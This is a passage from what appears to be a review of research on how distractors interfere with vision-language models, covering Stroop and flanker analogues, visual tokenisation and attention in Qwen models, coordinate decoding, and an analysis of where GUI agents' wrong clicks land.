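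A model that can't find the middle letter will still get a congruent string such as XXCXX right whichever letter it uses, because X and C call for the same response. Scores near 50% on incongruent strings might therefore reflect trouble counting positions rather than competition between two identified letters.

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight language models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published human data. In the flanker task, conflict raised the error rate by 12.5 percentage points in models and 5.9 in people, but the estimates were uncertain enough that the true difference could be zero. Only 18 of the models scored reliably above chance on congruent items, where the neighbours point the same way as the target. In those 18, conflict raised the error rate by about 32 points more than it did in people. Hou and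 colleagues note that a model can score well on congruent items by reading the neighbours instead of the target. Selecting models by this score may therefore have favoured those that neighbours mislead.

### The effect of model size

Wang, Li and colleagues mainly claim that larger models resolve conflicts better. The open models they tested had between 1 and 110 billion parameters. On the ordinary Stroop and flanker tasks, the smaller models were much less accurate on incongruent items than on congruent ones, while the larger models did about equally well on both.

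On the squared tasks, the small models performed at chance throughout. Larger ones scored above chance on congruent items and below it on incongruent ones, so the irrelevant information systematically pulled them towards the wrong answer. People show a similar sequence when an experimenter controls their processing time. With less than about 200 milliseconds they guess, with slightly more they make systematic errors on incongruent items, and after about 400 milliseconds they mostly recover. Wang, Li and colleagues therefore treat a model's parameter count as analogous to a person's processing time.

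The analogy between giving a person more time and using a larger model is loose. A person with 300 milliseconds and the same person with 600 differ only in the time available, whereas a small and a large model are separate systems, often with different training data and image encoders. Even the largest models did not recover on the squared tasks, so the last part of the human curve is missing there. Below-chance accuracy could also arise without any competition between answers, if a model applied the wrong rule and consistently matched the wrong feature.

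CogBattery partly supports the effect of model size. Conflict in the Stroop task reduced accuracy by 32 percentage points more in the 54 models than in people. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the excess was only 4 points, with a wide margin of uncertainty. For flankers, the excess in these nine models was 10 points, and only four of them showed any excess. Across all 13 tasks, larger models were not consistently closer to people. Neither study included the leading models of late 2026, so neither shows how much interference remains in them.

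### Where the competition arises

A wrong answer on a Stroop item could start in the image encoder, if the encoder represents the word more strongly than the colour, or later, when the model picks an answer. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, looked for the source in CLIP, an OpenAI model whose image encoder many VLMs have reused. CLIP turns an image and a caption into vectors and scores the match by the cosine of the angle between them. The researchers showed it 100 images of ten colour words, each printed in ten colours, and had it choose among captions that named different words or different ink colours.

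On the 90 incongruent images, CLIP chose the right word 97.8% of the time but the right ink colour only 20% of the time. SigLIP-2, a newer model of the same kind, got every word right but only about 5% of the colours. With the letters scrambled into a nonsense word, CLIP's answers matched the ink about 78% of the time. CLIP could therefore detect the colour, but a meaningful word overrode it.

Teker and colleagues then estimated a vector for each word and each ink colour from CLIP's responses to many images. The word vectors were about twice as long as the colour vectors on average (6.36 against 2.99). The colour vectors also pointed in much the same direction as one another, with a mean cosine of about 0.79. To test whether these vectors mattered, the researchers edited the representation of an image by subtracting one concept and adding another:

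$$E' = E - \mu_{\text{source}} + \mu_{\text{target}}.$$

Here $E$ is the image's vector, restricted to the dimensions that respond consistently to the concept, and $\mu_{\text{source}}$ and $\mu_{\text{target}}$ are the average vectors for the old and new concepts. An edit from "red" to "blue" succeeds if the image then matches the caption for blue better than the caption for red. Edits to the word succeeded for every pair, but edits to the ink colour succeeded for only 37%.

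The imbalance is therefore already present in CLIP before a language model receives the image. Its size is less certain, because the method may miss colour information spread thinly over many dimensions. The team ran the edits only on CLIP, so the results do not show how a model that writes answers would behave after the same change.

Interference also depends on later processing, in the language part of the model. Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, examined this part of InternVL 3.5 4B, a small VLM, with a tool that breaks a network's activity into many separate features. One group of features in layers 24 and 25 was more active when one incongruent Stroop item followed another. Switching the group off raised errors on incongruent items from 17.5% to 59.2% when the preceding item was congruent, and from 2.5% to 20.8% when it was incongruent. Errors on congruent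 items hardly increased. The features therefore help the model answer correctly under conflict, although they are active in many other contexts and have no clear interpretation. With them switched off, the model sometimes answered "ink" instead of a colour, so they may also help it keep track of what it was asked.

### Objects added to photographs

In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) built a test called Idis that adds objects to ordinary photographs, which are closer to a cluttered scene than rows of arrows or coloured words. They started with 4,050 pictures of a single main subject, such as a dog, bird or vehicle, and used an image generator to insert one to four other objects while leaving the subject in place. People checked the results. The model had to classify the subject.

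The added objects were aligned with the subject, in conflict with it or irrelevant to it. For example, a birdcage is aligned with a bird and in conflict with a vehicle, while a television is irrelevant to both. The team tested four VLMs with 7 to 9 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before answering. They sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length to compare long and short reasoning about the same picture.

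More distractors lowered accuracy at every length of reasoning, but the reasoning did not get noticeably longer. Larger distractors did more harm than smaller ones. Conflicting objects did the most harm, and aligned ones did little or none. This difference helps to rule out an artefact of the editing, because both kinds of edited picture had a higher resolution than the originals and had passed through an image generator.

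A second set of items, which placed extra figures around the diagrams of mathematics problems, gave similar results, except that irrelevant tables did more harm than conflicting shapes. Bae and colleagues suggest that this was because the tables were more unusual in that setting. Unlike distractors in the image, irrelevant sentences in the written question made the reasoning longer, and much of the loss in accuracy came with the extra length. A model's reasoning length would therefore be a poor sign of visual distraction and a poor substitute for human reaction time.

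The content of the reasoning was more informative. The researchers measured what share of the visual attributes mentioned in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's reasoning belonged to distractors. With conflicting distractors, accuracy was above 97% when this share was below a fifth and close to zero when it was above a half. The descriptions of distractors contributed to the errors. Accuracy rose when the researchers prevented the final answer from drawing on those passages, and fell when they did the same for passages about the target. The relationship between share and accuracy therefore doesn't only reflect the model describing the wrong object when it is already heading for a wrong answer.

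Bae and colleagues also told the models to identify the main object first and to reason only from its attributes. This raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points on the Idis photographs and by 1.8 to 4.0 points on a separate test in which the background of a picture suggests the wrong kind of bird. The gain on Idis may be small because the model still has to decide which object is the main one, since the question is the same for every photograph and can't name the subject. An instruction such as "click Review details" removes that uncertainty by naming the target.

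### The claim of human-like control

Psychologists use the term cognitive control for the ability to keep to a goal despite competing information. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that human-like control has emerged in VLMs from ordinary training, without any component designed for it. A congruency effect alone cannot establish this, because it measures how much irrelevant information affects responses, and a system with no control could show a very large effect. Better evidence would be a model that reduces the interference when circumstances call for it.

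Hu looked for conflict adaptation, the human tendency to handle a conflict better just after another conflict. Each image contained two coloured words, and the models had to name both ink colours in order. Of 13 VLMs, 12 gave the correct second colour a higher probability when the first word was incongruent than when it was congruent. The exception, a 72-billion-parameter model, made no errors in any condition and so had little room to improve. The two words never shared a colour, in ink or in meaning, so the effect could not have come from repeating an earlier answer, a common confound in the human experiments.

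Hu points out a simpler explanation. If the first word is RED in red ink, the correct answer is "red" whether the task is to read the word or name the ink. If it is RED in blue ink, the answer "blue" shows that the task is to name the ink, and the model has that answer in its context when it names the second colour. The first conflict may therefore serve as an example of the task without increasing control.

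Dependence on prompt wording is also evidence against a stable ability. When Teker and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct on incongruent Stroop images, it named the ink color correctly 60.0% of the time after a short question. A longer prompt that told it to ignore the written word lowered accuracy to 31.1%. Across other phrasings, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. A person who understood the task probably wouldn't vary this much or do worse when told to ignore the word.

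*Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (Patel, Wang and Fan, 2025) reports that the leading language models of the time failed the colour Stroop task as the list of words grew longer, and concludes that their attention mechanism lacks executive control. That is too strong as a general conclusion, since Hu's 72-billion-parameter model had a perfect score. But Hu's images had only two words, and success on a short display evidently does not guarantee success on a long one.

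CogBattery allows the most direct comparison with people, although its tasks are all in text and leave out the time pressure of the originals. In the Stroop task, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 55.5% in models and from 97.6% to 92.5% in people, so the drop was about seven times as large in the models. On incongruent items, models answered with the written word 38% of the time and people did so 4% of the time.

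If the Stroop, flanker and go/no-go tasks (the last requires withholding a response) all used one general capacity for control, a model that did well on one should tend to do well on the others. Hou and colleagues tested whether grouping their tasks by psychological ability, with control as one of five groups, helped to predict the scores of unseen model families. The grouping did not reliably improve the predictions, and about one in seven random groupings did at least as well. The evidence for a general capacity is therefore weak, though this result does not rule it out. VLMs are clearly susceptible to interference, and larger ones often overcome it, but these findings do not show that they overcome it in the way people do.

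### From answers to clicks

In all of these conflict tests the model answers a question, whereas an agent has to click the right element, so a matching neighbour can have a different effect. If three arrows all point left, the outer two lead to the same correct answer as the middle one. If an invoice page has two "Pay now" buttons, one for each of two invoices, the labels match, but clicking the wrong button pays the wrong bill. A neighbour that would be harmless or even helpful in a flanker task could therefore be the most dangerous one for an agent.

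A model can read a label correctly and still return the location of a neighbouring element, or it can click in the right place even though it would misread the label if asked. Scores from Stroop and flanker tests therefore can't be converted into rates of wrong clicks.

*I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025) tested how well VLMs such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 could locate a target among distractors, as in human visual search studies. In one version, the models named the quarter of the image that contained the target, and in another they returned its coordinates. The coordinate version scored the distance between the chosen point and the centre of the target. A point on a distractor gets the same score as a point on empty background at the same distance, so the score can't show whether a distractor attracted the response.

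Spacing is the other missing variable. Wang, Li and colleagues varied the font, the background, and the symbols' size and position, but do not report varying the gap between target and flankers. Bae and colleagues controlled the number and type of added objects and examined the effect of size, but not of distance from the subject. Neither study can therefore show whether a model's wrong answers came from perception or selection.

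## From pixels to a click inside the model

A VLM turns a screenshot into a click by passing it through an image encoder and then a language model. A neighbouring element can interfere when the encoder compresses the pixels, when the language model matches the instruction to part of the image, and when the model turns that match into a position. Alibaba's open Qwen models are a convenient example because their designs are public and many GUI agents build on them. Closed models such as Google's Gemini may work differently.

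### Cutting the screenshot into tokens

The encoder described in the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) cuts an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. After many layers of processing, a small network called the merger joins each two-by-two block of patches into one visual token, which covers 28 by 28 pixels. Qwen3-VL keeps the two-by-two merger (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025), but its patches are 16 pixels wide, according to *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026), so each token covers 32 by 32 pixels. At that size, a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels becomes 60 columns and 34 rows of tokens, or 2,040 in total.

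On the invoice page, "Review details" ends at pixel 1360 and "Pay now" begins at pixel 1376, a boundary between two tokens, so the buttons share no token. Halving the screenshot's width and height moves these edges to pixels 680 and 688. The token from 672 to 704 then contains the end of one button and the start of the other.

Toolbar icons are packed more closely. In a row of 16-pixel icons with 8-pixel gaps, starting at the left edge of a 32-pixel token, the first token contains one whole icon and the left half of the second. The next token contains the right half of the second icon and all of the third, and the one after that contains only the fourth. The pattern then repeats. No token can contain two whole icons, because two icons and the gap between them take up 40 pixels, but in a grid of such icons a token can include parts of four.

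Halving the image's width and height leaves icons 8 pixels wide with 4-pixel gaps. Three icons and two gaps fit exactly into 32 pixels, so the first token now contains three whole icons, and in a grid it could contain nine. Each icon also shrinks from 256 pixels to 64.

Software often shrinks screenshots without the user asking. Hugging Face's *preprocessor config* for a Qwen3-VL model, a file of image settings, lists a maximum of 1,310,720 pixels. Software that enforces this limit reduces a 1920 by 1080 screenshot by about a fifth in each direction. Google's open Gemma 4 instead uses a fixed number of tokens per image, at most 1,089, regardless of the image's size. On the same screenshot, each token represents about 1,900 pixels, compared with 1,024 in Qwen3-VL. Cropping the screenshot helps a model with a fixed token count, but enlarging the whole screenshot does not.

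### What a shared token can hold

A model may still be able to tell apart two icons that share a token. The merger joins the vectors of the four patches end to end before compressing them, so the order of the patches is still available, unlike in the pooling layers of the small classifiers that suffered from crowding. A token can also hold a lot of information. The encoder examined in *ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) turns the 3,072 colour values of each 32-by-32-pixel square into a vector of 2,048 numbers, which could easily record a printer icon on the left and half a magnifying glass on the right.

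*ResVision* tested this on Qwen3.8, a later model with tokens of the same size, by placing 6 to 20 small shapes in a strip ten tokens wide. A linear classifier trained to read the number of shapes from the visual tokens was right every time. Given the same tokens, the language model scored at least 93% with fewer than ten shapes, 27% with exactly ten, and zero in every test with more. The encoder's output therefore still contained the count, but the language model failed to use it.

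The classifier's task may have been easier than the language model's, because the total ink in the strip rises with the number of shapes. Counting also differs from clicking, which requires a location. Each token carries a single row and column number, so two icons in the same token share the same numbers. To click the right one, the model has to infer each icon's position within the square from the contents of the vector.

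Some of that detail gets lost. *ResVision* fitted linear decoders to reconstruct the original pixels from the tokens, and they recovered less than half of the variation in patterns that repeat more often than about every 42 pixels. Qwen models can read button labels whose strokes are much finer than this, so linear reconstruction must underestimate what the tokens contain. A second test is more worrying for small targets. Shifting a fine striped pattern by half a cycle, so that light and dark stripes changed places, greatly altered the vectors after the first encoding step but hardly altered the final tokens. The encoder may therefore preserve the identity of a small detail better than its exact position.

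A neighbour can also affect a token that it doesn't overlap, because attention inside the encoder passes information between patches. *ResVision* cropped 50 images more and more tightly around a patch whose pixels stayed the same. At the tightest crop, the cosine similarity between the patch's token and its token from the full image was 0.389, compared with 0.264 for unrelated tokens. This is causal evidence that a patch's surroundings affect its token, although cropping also changed the patch's position in the image, which may explain part of the difference.

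In 28 of the 32 layers of Qwen2.5-VL's encoder, patches exchange information only within windows of 112 by 112 pixels. The other four layers connect the whole image. Two neighboring icons can therefore influence each other in every layer if they share a window, but in only four if a window border separates them. If this mixing causes errors, moving the whole toolbar a few pixels might change the error rate even though the icons' spacing stays the same.

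Qwen3-VL provides another path for fine detail by adding features from three levels of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model. A test of the final visual tokens alone would therefore miss some of what the language model receives.

### Matching the instruction to the image

The language model receives the visual tokens first and the user's instruction after them. It processes all of this in one pass, called prefill, and then writes its answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. At each layer, every position collects information from earlier positions through attention. Let $q$ be a vector that represents what the current position is looking for, $k_i$ a vector that represents what visual token $i$ offers, and $d$ the length of both. Counting only the visual tokens, the weight on token $i$ is

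$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}.$$

Suppose the expression inside the exponential is 5.0 for a token on "Review details" and 4.6 for one on "Pay now". The first token then gets about 60% of their combined weight and the second 40%, so the position receives a mixture of information from both buttons. This need not cause an error, because a model has dozens of layers with many attention heads in each, and other heads may pick out the right button cleanly.

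Lin, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Before Decoding?*, argue that prefill settles which element the model will click, while decoding only refines the position. They recorded attention to the image from the last position of the input, and then from each token of the answer, averaged over all layers. If $a_i$ is this averaged attention, scaled to sum to one, and $p_i$ is the location of token $i$ on the screen, the centre and spread of the attention are

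$$\mu = \sum_i a_i\, p_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sum_i a_i\, \lVert p_i - \mu \rVert^2.$$

When Qwen3-VL-8B was tested on ScreenSpot-Pro, its attention was widely spread at the end of prefill and narrowed sharply once the model began generating output. The centre of attention settled near the target when the final click was correct, but stayed much farther away throughout when the click was wrong. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern on two other benchmarks and with GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a model built for interfaces.

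These traces are correlational and support a weaker conclusion than the one Lin and colleagues draw. A large spread could come from two competing buttons or from thin attention across the whole screen. If two buttons receive equal attention, the centre lies between them, so a centre far from the target does not mean the model overlooked it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that spread and centre do not directly measure selection.

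A bigger problem with the claim that decoding rarely corrects an early mistake is that the team grouped the trials by whether the final click was right. If a model initially favoured "Pay now" and then recovered, its click counted as correct, so the group of wrong clicks contains only failures to recover. A fairer test would group trials by where attention pointed at the end of prefill, then count how many of those that pointed to the wrong place still ended in a correct click. Recovery is possible in principle, since each new token of the answer attends to the stored image again.

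Lin and colleagues also intervened. Their method, Re-Prefill, runs the image and instruction through the model a second time before it answers, with selected visual tokens from the first pass placed in front. In the first pass, the visual tokens come before the instruction and so cannot take it into account. In the second, they can. The team compared several versions on ScreenSpot-Pro, with the same zoom step in all of them:

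| Version | Click accuracy |
|---|---|
| No second pass | 65.8% |
| First-pass visual tokens repeated, without a second pass | 66.0% |
| Second pass guided by randomly chosen tokens | 69.1% |
| Second pass guided by all visual tokens | 69.4% |
| Second pass guided by the tokens with the most attention | 70.1% |

This is causal evidence that processing the image again, with the instruction available, improves clicks. It is much weaker evidence that attention is a guide to the competing elements, because choosing tokens by attention gained only one point, or about 16 of the benchmark's items, over choosing them at random. The comparison also does not show whether the clicks that improved had previously landed on neighbours.

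Experiments on photographs give stronger evidence about the order of events. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) set the output of attention heads to zero. Removing the heads most important for naming an object badly damaged the model's ability to locate it, although few of these heads were among the most important for locating. Removing heads that mattered for neither task did little harm. Together with a second intervention that blocked attention, this suggests that VLMs first identify an object and then work out where its edges are. If the same holds for buttons, a model that has picked out "Pay now" in the first step will then locate it accurately.

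Only a small set of heads seems to do this. *Gaze Heads* (2026) likewise found a few heads whose attention follows the part of an image the model is describing. Averaging over every layer and head, as Lin and colleagues did, could easily hide a clear selection by a few heads.

### Writing the coordinates

Qwen2.5-VL writes positions in pixels, and Qwen3-VL writes them on a scale from 0 to 1000. In most grounding tests, the model picks the most likely digit at each step. As a result, it can click on the target's neighbour even when it gives the target a slightly higher probability.

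The model can click the wrong button even when it gives the correct one more probability. For example, the invoice buttons could be slightly farther to the right, with the centre of "Review details" at 700 on the scale and the centre of "Pay now" at 792. The model gives "Review details", the correct button, 60% of its probability, split evenly between numbers just below 700 and numbers from 700 upwards. The other 40% goes to numbers around 792. The first digit has a 30% probability of being 6 and a 70% probability of being 7, because all of the probability for "Pay now" and half of that for "Review details" is on numbers that begin with 7. The model therefore writes 7. Among the numbers that begin with 7, those around 792 have 40 of the 70 points and those just above 700 have 30, so the model writes 9 and the click pays the invoice.

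In this example, the click lands well inside one of the buttons. To click between them, the model would have to average their positions. In the original layout, the buttons' centres are at pixels 1280 ("Review details") and 1456 ("Pay now"). If "Review details" gets 60% of the weight, the average is pixel 1350, which is inside that button but only 10 pixels from its edge. Equal weights give pixel 1368, in the middle of the gap. If "Review details" gets 40%, the average is pixel 1386, which is on "Pay now".

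Blending can also happen without an explicit average, if the model's estimate of each candidate's position is uncertain. Suppose each candidate is represented by a bell curve of the same height, with standard deviation $s$. When the centres are more than $2s$ apart, the combined curve has two peaks, and the most likely point is close to one of the candidates. When they are closer, the peaks merge into one halfway between them. For toolbar icons with centres 24 pixels apart, an uncertainty of 12 pixels is enough to make the midpoint the most likely place to click. For the two invoice buttons, it would take 88 pixels. We should expect more clicks between elements in dense toolbars and more swaps between large buttons. Similarly, people judging the gap in a crowded ring made blending errors when the target and flankers were alike, and swap errors when they differed more.

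Chauhan and Ilyasov (2026), in *Decoupling What from Where*, came across a real case in which a competing answer drew clicks away from the target. They trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model, on recordings of people using Android phones. Their software had stored every typing action with the position (0, 0), the top left corner of the screen. A model that was not told which kind of action to expect put only 4.3% of its clicks exactly in that corner. Yet retraining it without the typing actions raised the share of predictions close to the target by nearly seven percentage points. The typing actions had apparently shifted many other clicks towards the corner without placing them exactly there.

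Because the model was retrained, this evidence is causal, though retraining also changed the mix of examples the model learned from. The competing answer came from the training data, not from an element on the screen, so the result shows that a competing answer can shift the coordinates but not that neighbouring buttons do so. Chauhan and Ilyasov also found that a software fault had replaced the two-dimensional positions of the image tokens with a single running number. The fault lowered the score by nine points, so models evidently rely heavily on each token's row and column when they write coordinates.

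### What the digit scores show

Before a model writes a digit, it gives every possible digit a score, called a logit. In *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined whether these scores differ between kinds of error. They scattered icons over Windows wallpapers and asked two models with 2 billion parameters, ShowUI and UGround, to find one of them. A wrong click counted as "biased" if it fell close to the target, "misleading" if it fell on or near another icon, and "confusion" if it fell near no icon.

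The procedure checks the distance to the target first, so a click in the middle of an adjacent icon counts as biased if that icon is close enough to the target, even though the model chose the wrong element. Tao and colleagues interpret biased clicks as cases where the model recognised the target but missed slightly, but in a dense toolbar some of them may be swaps with a neighbouring icon. For flankers, the procedure should first check whether the click landed on another element.

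They then defined a Peak Sharpness Score for the digit that matters most in each coordinate. Let $v_0, \dots, v_9$ be the scores for the ten digits and $m$ the highest of them, at digit $p$. The formula takes the average slope from digit 0 up to $p$ and from $p$ down to digit 9, combines the two slopes and multiplies the result by $m$. An average slope depends only on its two end points, so the steps in between cancel. Whenever the peak is not at 0 or 9, the whole formula reduces to

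$$\text{PSS} = m \left( m - \frac{v_0 + v_9}{2} \right).$$

The scores of the other digits do not appear in $m$. With raw logits, a model would get the same $m$ whether it scored 7 almost as high as 6 or far lower. The reported averages are all below 1, which suggests that the team rescaled the scores, perhaps into probabilities. A high score for another digit would then lower $m$, but $m$ would measure little more than the model's confidence in its top digit.

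On ScreenSpot, an older and easier benchmark, ShowUI's average score was 0.59 for correct clicks, 0.54 for misses close to the target and 0.40 for other misses. UGround's averages followed the same order, at 0.52, 0.43 and 0.25. Qwen2-VL-7B, a general model, showed almost no difference between the three groups. The standard deviations were around 0.3, so the groups overlapped heavily and the score could not reliably show whether an individual click was wrong.

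This evidence is correlational. Tao and colleagues conclude that a low score means the model failed to recognise the target, but ScreenSpot does not record where the other elements are, so they could not separate clicks on a distractor from clicks on nothing. There are separate figures for perplexity, a simpler measure of confidence. It was 1.12 for correct clicks, 1.30 for clicks near another icon and 1.33 for clicks near none. A perplexity of 1.30 means the model typically gave each token it wrote a probability of about 77%. Some of those tokens may be easily predicted punctuation, but the models were evidently fairly confident even when they clicked near the wrong icon.

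Tao and colleagues also cropped the screenshot to 80% of its width and height around the first predicted click and had the model predict again. ShowUI's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 79.0%. The crop caused the improvement, but it mostly removes the edges of the screen and leaves an adjacent icon in view, so the gain cannot show that flankers caused the original errors.

### Choosing a region directly

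A model can also point to a part of the image without writing coordinates. *GUI-Actor* (2025) replaces the coordinates in the answer with a special token that stands for the place to act. A small added network compares this token's vector with that of every visual token, using the attention formula above, and produces a weight for each square of the screen.

In training, every square that the target's box touches counts as correct. If $n$ squares touch the box, the ideal weight is $1/n$ on each of them and zero elsewhere, and the training penalty grows as the model's weights depart from this:

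$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i \in \text{target}} \frac{1}{n} \log \frac{1/n}{a_i}.$$

The model can thus learn that any point on a button is acceptable, whereas training on a single point penalizes harmless deviations. But a square that contains parts of two icons counts as correct whichever icon is the target, so training gives the model no reason to prefer one icon to the other within that square.

The developers trained *GUI-Actor* and two versions that write coordinates on the same data, starting from the same base model, Qwen2-VL-7B. On ScreenSpot-Pro, *GUI-Actor* reached 40.7%, while the version that wrote a point reached 15.6% and the one that wrote a box 13.8%. On the easier ScreenSpot, *GUI-Actor* led the point version by only 88.3% to 85.1%. This is causal evidence that the output stage matters for small targets on large screens, but the comparison doesn't distinguish clicks on neighbours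 from other misses.

In another version, the team froze the base model and trained only the added parts. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 1.6% to 22.9%. The base model must already have represented a good deal about where things were on the screen, although it could not output those positions as numbers. However, the added network has about 100 million parameters and could have learned some of the task itself.

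Region weights also make rival candidates visible. When the team sampled several answers from a model that writes coordinates, the points were mostly almost identical, such as (0.898, 0.667) and (0.899, 0.666). The location is usually fixed before such a model writes its answer. *GUI-Actor* produces several separate candidates in one pass, and its accuracy rises substantially if a correct element anywhere in the top three counts as a success. The right element is therefore often among the leading candidates when the first choice is wrong. The team added a second model that checks whether each candidate, marked with a red circle, fits the instruction. This raised the score on ScreenSpot-Pro to 44.2%.

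Pointing to squares can be inaccurate when elements are small and close together. The squares in *GUI-Actor* are 28 pixels wide, and an icon may lie across two of them. *GUI-Actor* therefore groups adjacent squares with high weights and adds each group's weighted centre to the list of candidates. This works well for one icon on a boundary, but if squares on two neighbouring icons have high weights, they may form one group whose centre lies in the gap between the icons.

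*GUI-JEV* (2026) avoids the average by choosing in two steps. It first picks the square with the highest weight, then one of 64 smaller cells inside it. With 32-pixel squares, each cell would be 4 pixels wide, small enough to separate two icons that share a token. The second step can't leave the chosen square, so if the first step picks a square on "Pay now", the click stays there.

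## Where wrong clicks land

To find out what wrong clicks hit, Zhang and colleagues ran their ten small models on ScreenSpot-Pro, MMBench-GUI, OSWorld-G, UI-Vision (a benchmark of desktop software) and 5,000 held-out examples from a training set called Click100K. This gave 161,640 predictions. They left out the OSWorld-G instructions that a model should refuse, so every example has a target on the screen.

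### Elements and background

The team used OmniParser-v2, a program that detects elements in screenshots, to determine whether each wrong click fell on another interface element or on the background. They also checked whether the click fell inside a rectangle centred on the target, with three times the target's width and height. These two checks give four types of error: near-element, near-background, far-element and far-background.

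Suppose "Review details" is 160 pixels wide and 40 high, so the rectangle measures 480 by 120. A click in the middle of "Pay now" is a near-element error, and a click in the gap between the buttons is a near-background error. A click on a "Log out" link in the corner of the screen is a far-element error.

Between 74% and 88% of misses landed on another element, depending on the dataset. For individual models on individual datasets, the share ranged from 64% to 95%. Far-element errors were the largest category in all fifty combinations of model and dataset.

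Elements cover a good part of most screens, so even random clicks would often hit one. On the screenshots that each model got wrong, the median share of random clicks that would hit an element was between 22.7% and 39.3% across the five datasets, compared with 74.3% to 88.8% for the models' actual misses.

Random clicking is a weak rival explanation, however. Developers train these models on points inside elements, so a model that has misread the instruction or doesn't recognise an icon will still tend to click on an element. The high share of wrong clicks that land on elements is therefore not enough to show that another element drew the click away from the target.

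On ScreenSpot-Pro, a model's accuracy is also a poor guide to how often it clicks the wrong element. GUI-Libra-8B is more accurate than UI-TARS-1.5-7B (54.8% against 49.7%), but it clicks wrong elements more often (38.2% of all predictions against 33.0%). Across nine models, accuracy and element errors were almost uncorrelated on this benchmark, although they had a strong negative correlation on MMBench-GUI and OSWorld-G.

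### Agreement between models

If particular elements attract clicks, different models should click the same ones. Among examples that at least two models got wrong, 55% to 79% had a distractor that at least two models clicked. Among examples that at least five models got wrong, 13% to 28% had a distractor that at least five models clicked.

The figure for five models is much stronger evidence. If ten models all miss the target on a screen with 50 distractors and pick distractors at random, the chance that at least two pick the same one is about 62%, because there are so many pairs of models. The chance that five pick the same one is about 1 in 25,000.

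Most of the ten models descend from Alibaba's Qwen models, so they may share mistakes because they inherited the same weaknesses. The benchmark's label could also be wrong, and the models' shared answer right. When Zhang and colleagues later collected shared distractors as training material, they allowed for wrong labels by having another model check every pair.

### Near the target and far from it

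Most misses are far from the target, but the area far from the target is also much larger. To allow for this, the team compared the density of errors inside and outside the rectangle. If $e$ is the share of wrong clicks inside it and $a$ is its share of the screenshot's area, the ratio of the two densities is

$$R = \frac{e/a}{(1-e)/(1-a)}.$$

The rectangle around "Review details" covers 2.8% of a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen. If it contained 20% of the misses, misses would be almost nine times as dense inside it as outside, even though the other 80% landed far from it.

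The measured ratio was at least 2.70 for every model on every dataset, with rectangles from two to five times the target's size. The true ratios are probably higher, because the rectangle includes the target, where no miss can land. The team also averaged the rectangle's area over all examples, but models more often miss small targets, which have small rectangles.

Interference from neighbours would produce this pattern, but so could the layout of screens. The formula compares errors with area and does not account for how many elements that area contains. A toolbar is packed with icons, while the document below it may have few elements or none, so even a model that picked wrong elements at random would make denser errors around a toolbar target. Designers also tend to put related functions together, so the element most easily confused with the target is often close to it.

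A far-element error can also land close to the target. In a row of 16-pixel icons with 8-pixel gaps, the rectangle around one icon ends exactly at the centre of the next, so a click on the outer half of that flanker counts as a far-element error. The far-element category must therefore include some flankers of small targets. The team reports the four categories only for the three-by-three rectangle.

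Flankers probably don't account for most of the far-element errors. The crowding that occurs when two elements share a visual token works only over short distances, so it can't explain a click on the other side of the screen. Such a click can result from a failure of selection, because the language model compares the instruction with the whole image. Most likely, proximity to the target raises an element's risk of being clicked by mistake, but most wrong clicks still land on elements outside the target's immediate surroundings.

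### Other explanations for the misses

Some misses may be aiming errors, in which the model finds the target but clicks slightly off it. These would land close to the target, so they can't account for the largest category. They could account for a good part of the near errors, including many near-element ones, because a click that overshoots a toolbar icon is likely to hit the next one.

*ScaleDiag* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough test of how much target size matters by cropping screenshots around the true target, which enlarged it relative to the image. Cropping turned 24.1% of the full-screen errors into hits and only 1.3% of the hits into errors. It also removed distractors and usually centered the target, so size alone does not explain the gain. Even with these changes, about three quarters of the errors remained.

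Researchers disagree about what causes these errors. *BAMI* (2026) attributes them mainly to high resolution, which makes clicks imprecise, and intricate elements, which make the choice of target ambiguous. *Spatially Stable GUI Grounding via Zoom Consistency Loss* reports that models understand the target well enough but can't keep a stable focus on cluttered, high-resolution screens.

Faulty labels and ambiguous instructions could also make correct clicks look wrong. Zhang and colleagues showed 500 randomly chosen element errors to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, with the target and the clicked element marked in different colours. The model judged that only the labelled target fitted the instruction in 94% of them. Zhang and colleagues report no human check of these judgements. The figure covers element errors in general, and wrong labels are probably more common among the cases where many models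 agree.

A valid instruction can still leave the target hard to pick out. When Liu and colleagues added descriptions of the target's appearance and its position relative to its neighbours, average accuracy rose from 57.6% to 69.1%, and misses fell by over a quarter. GPT-5.2 wrote these descriptions after seeing the target highlighted, so they give more help than a user normally would. The result still suggests that unclear instructions and distractors often combine to cause errors, since a fuller description gives the model more information for ruling out the alternatives.

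The element detector makes mistakes too. Two people inspected its output for 100 screenshots, and in 87 of them at most 5% of the elements were false detections. They did not count elements the detector missed, and a click on a missed element would look like a background click. In a separate check, people confirmed 92 of 100 clicks that the procedure had labelled as non-target. If 8% of the element errors were misclassified and another 6% came from bad labels or instructions, the lowest median share of element errors would fall from 74% to about 64%, still far above the level for random clicking.

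The definition of an element is a bigger concern. The detector also boxes any text it recognises, and a single box can cover up to 35% of the screenshot. A click on a heading or a large panel can therefore count as an element error even though it does nothing. The share of misses that would press a wrong button must be lower than the 74% to 88% counted as element errors, but the team does not report how much lower.

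### Confused elements and invented ones

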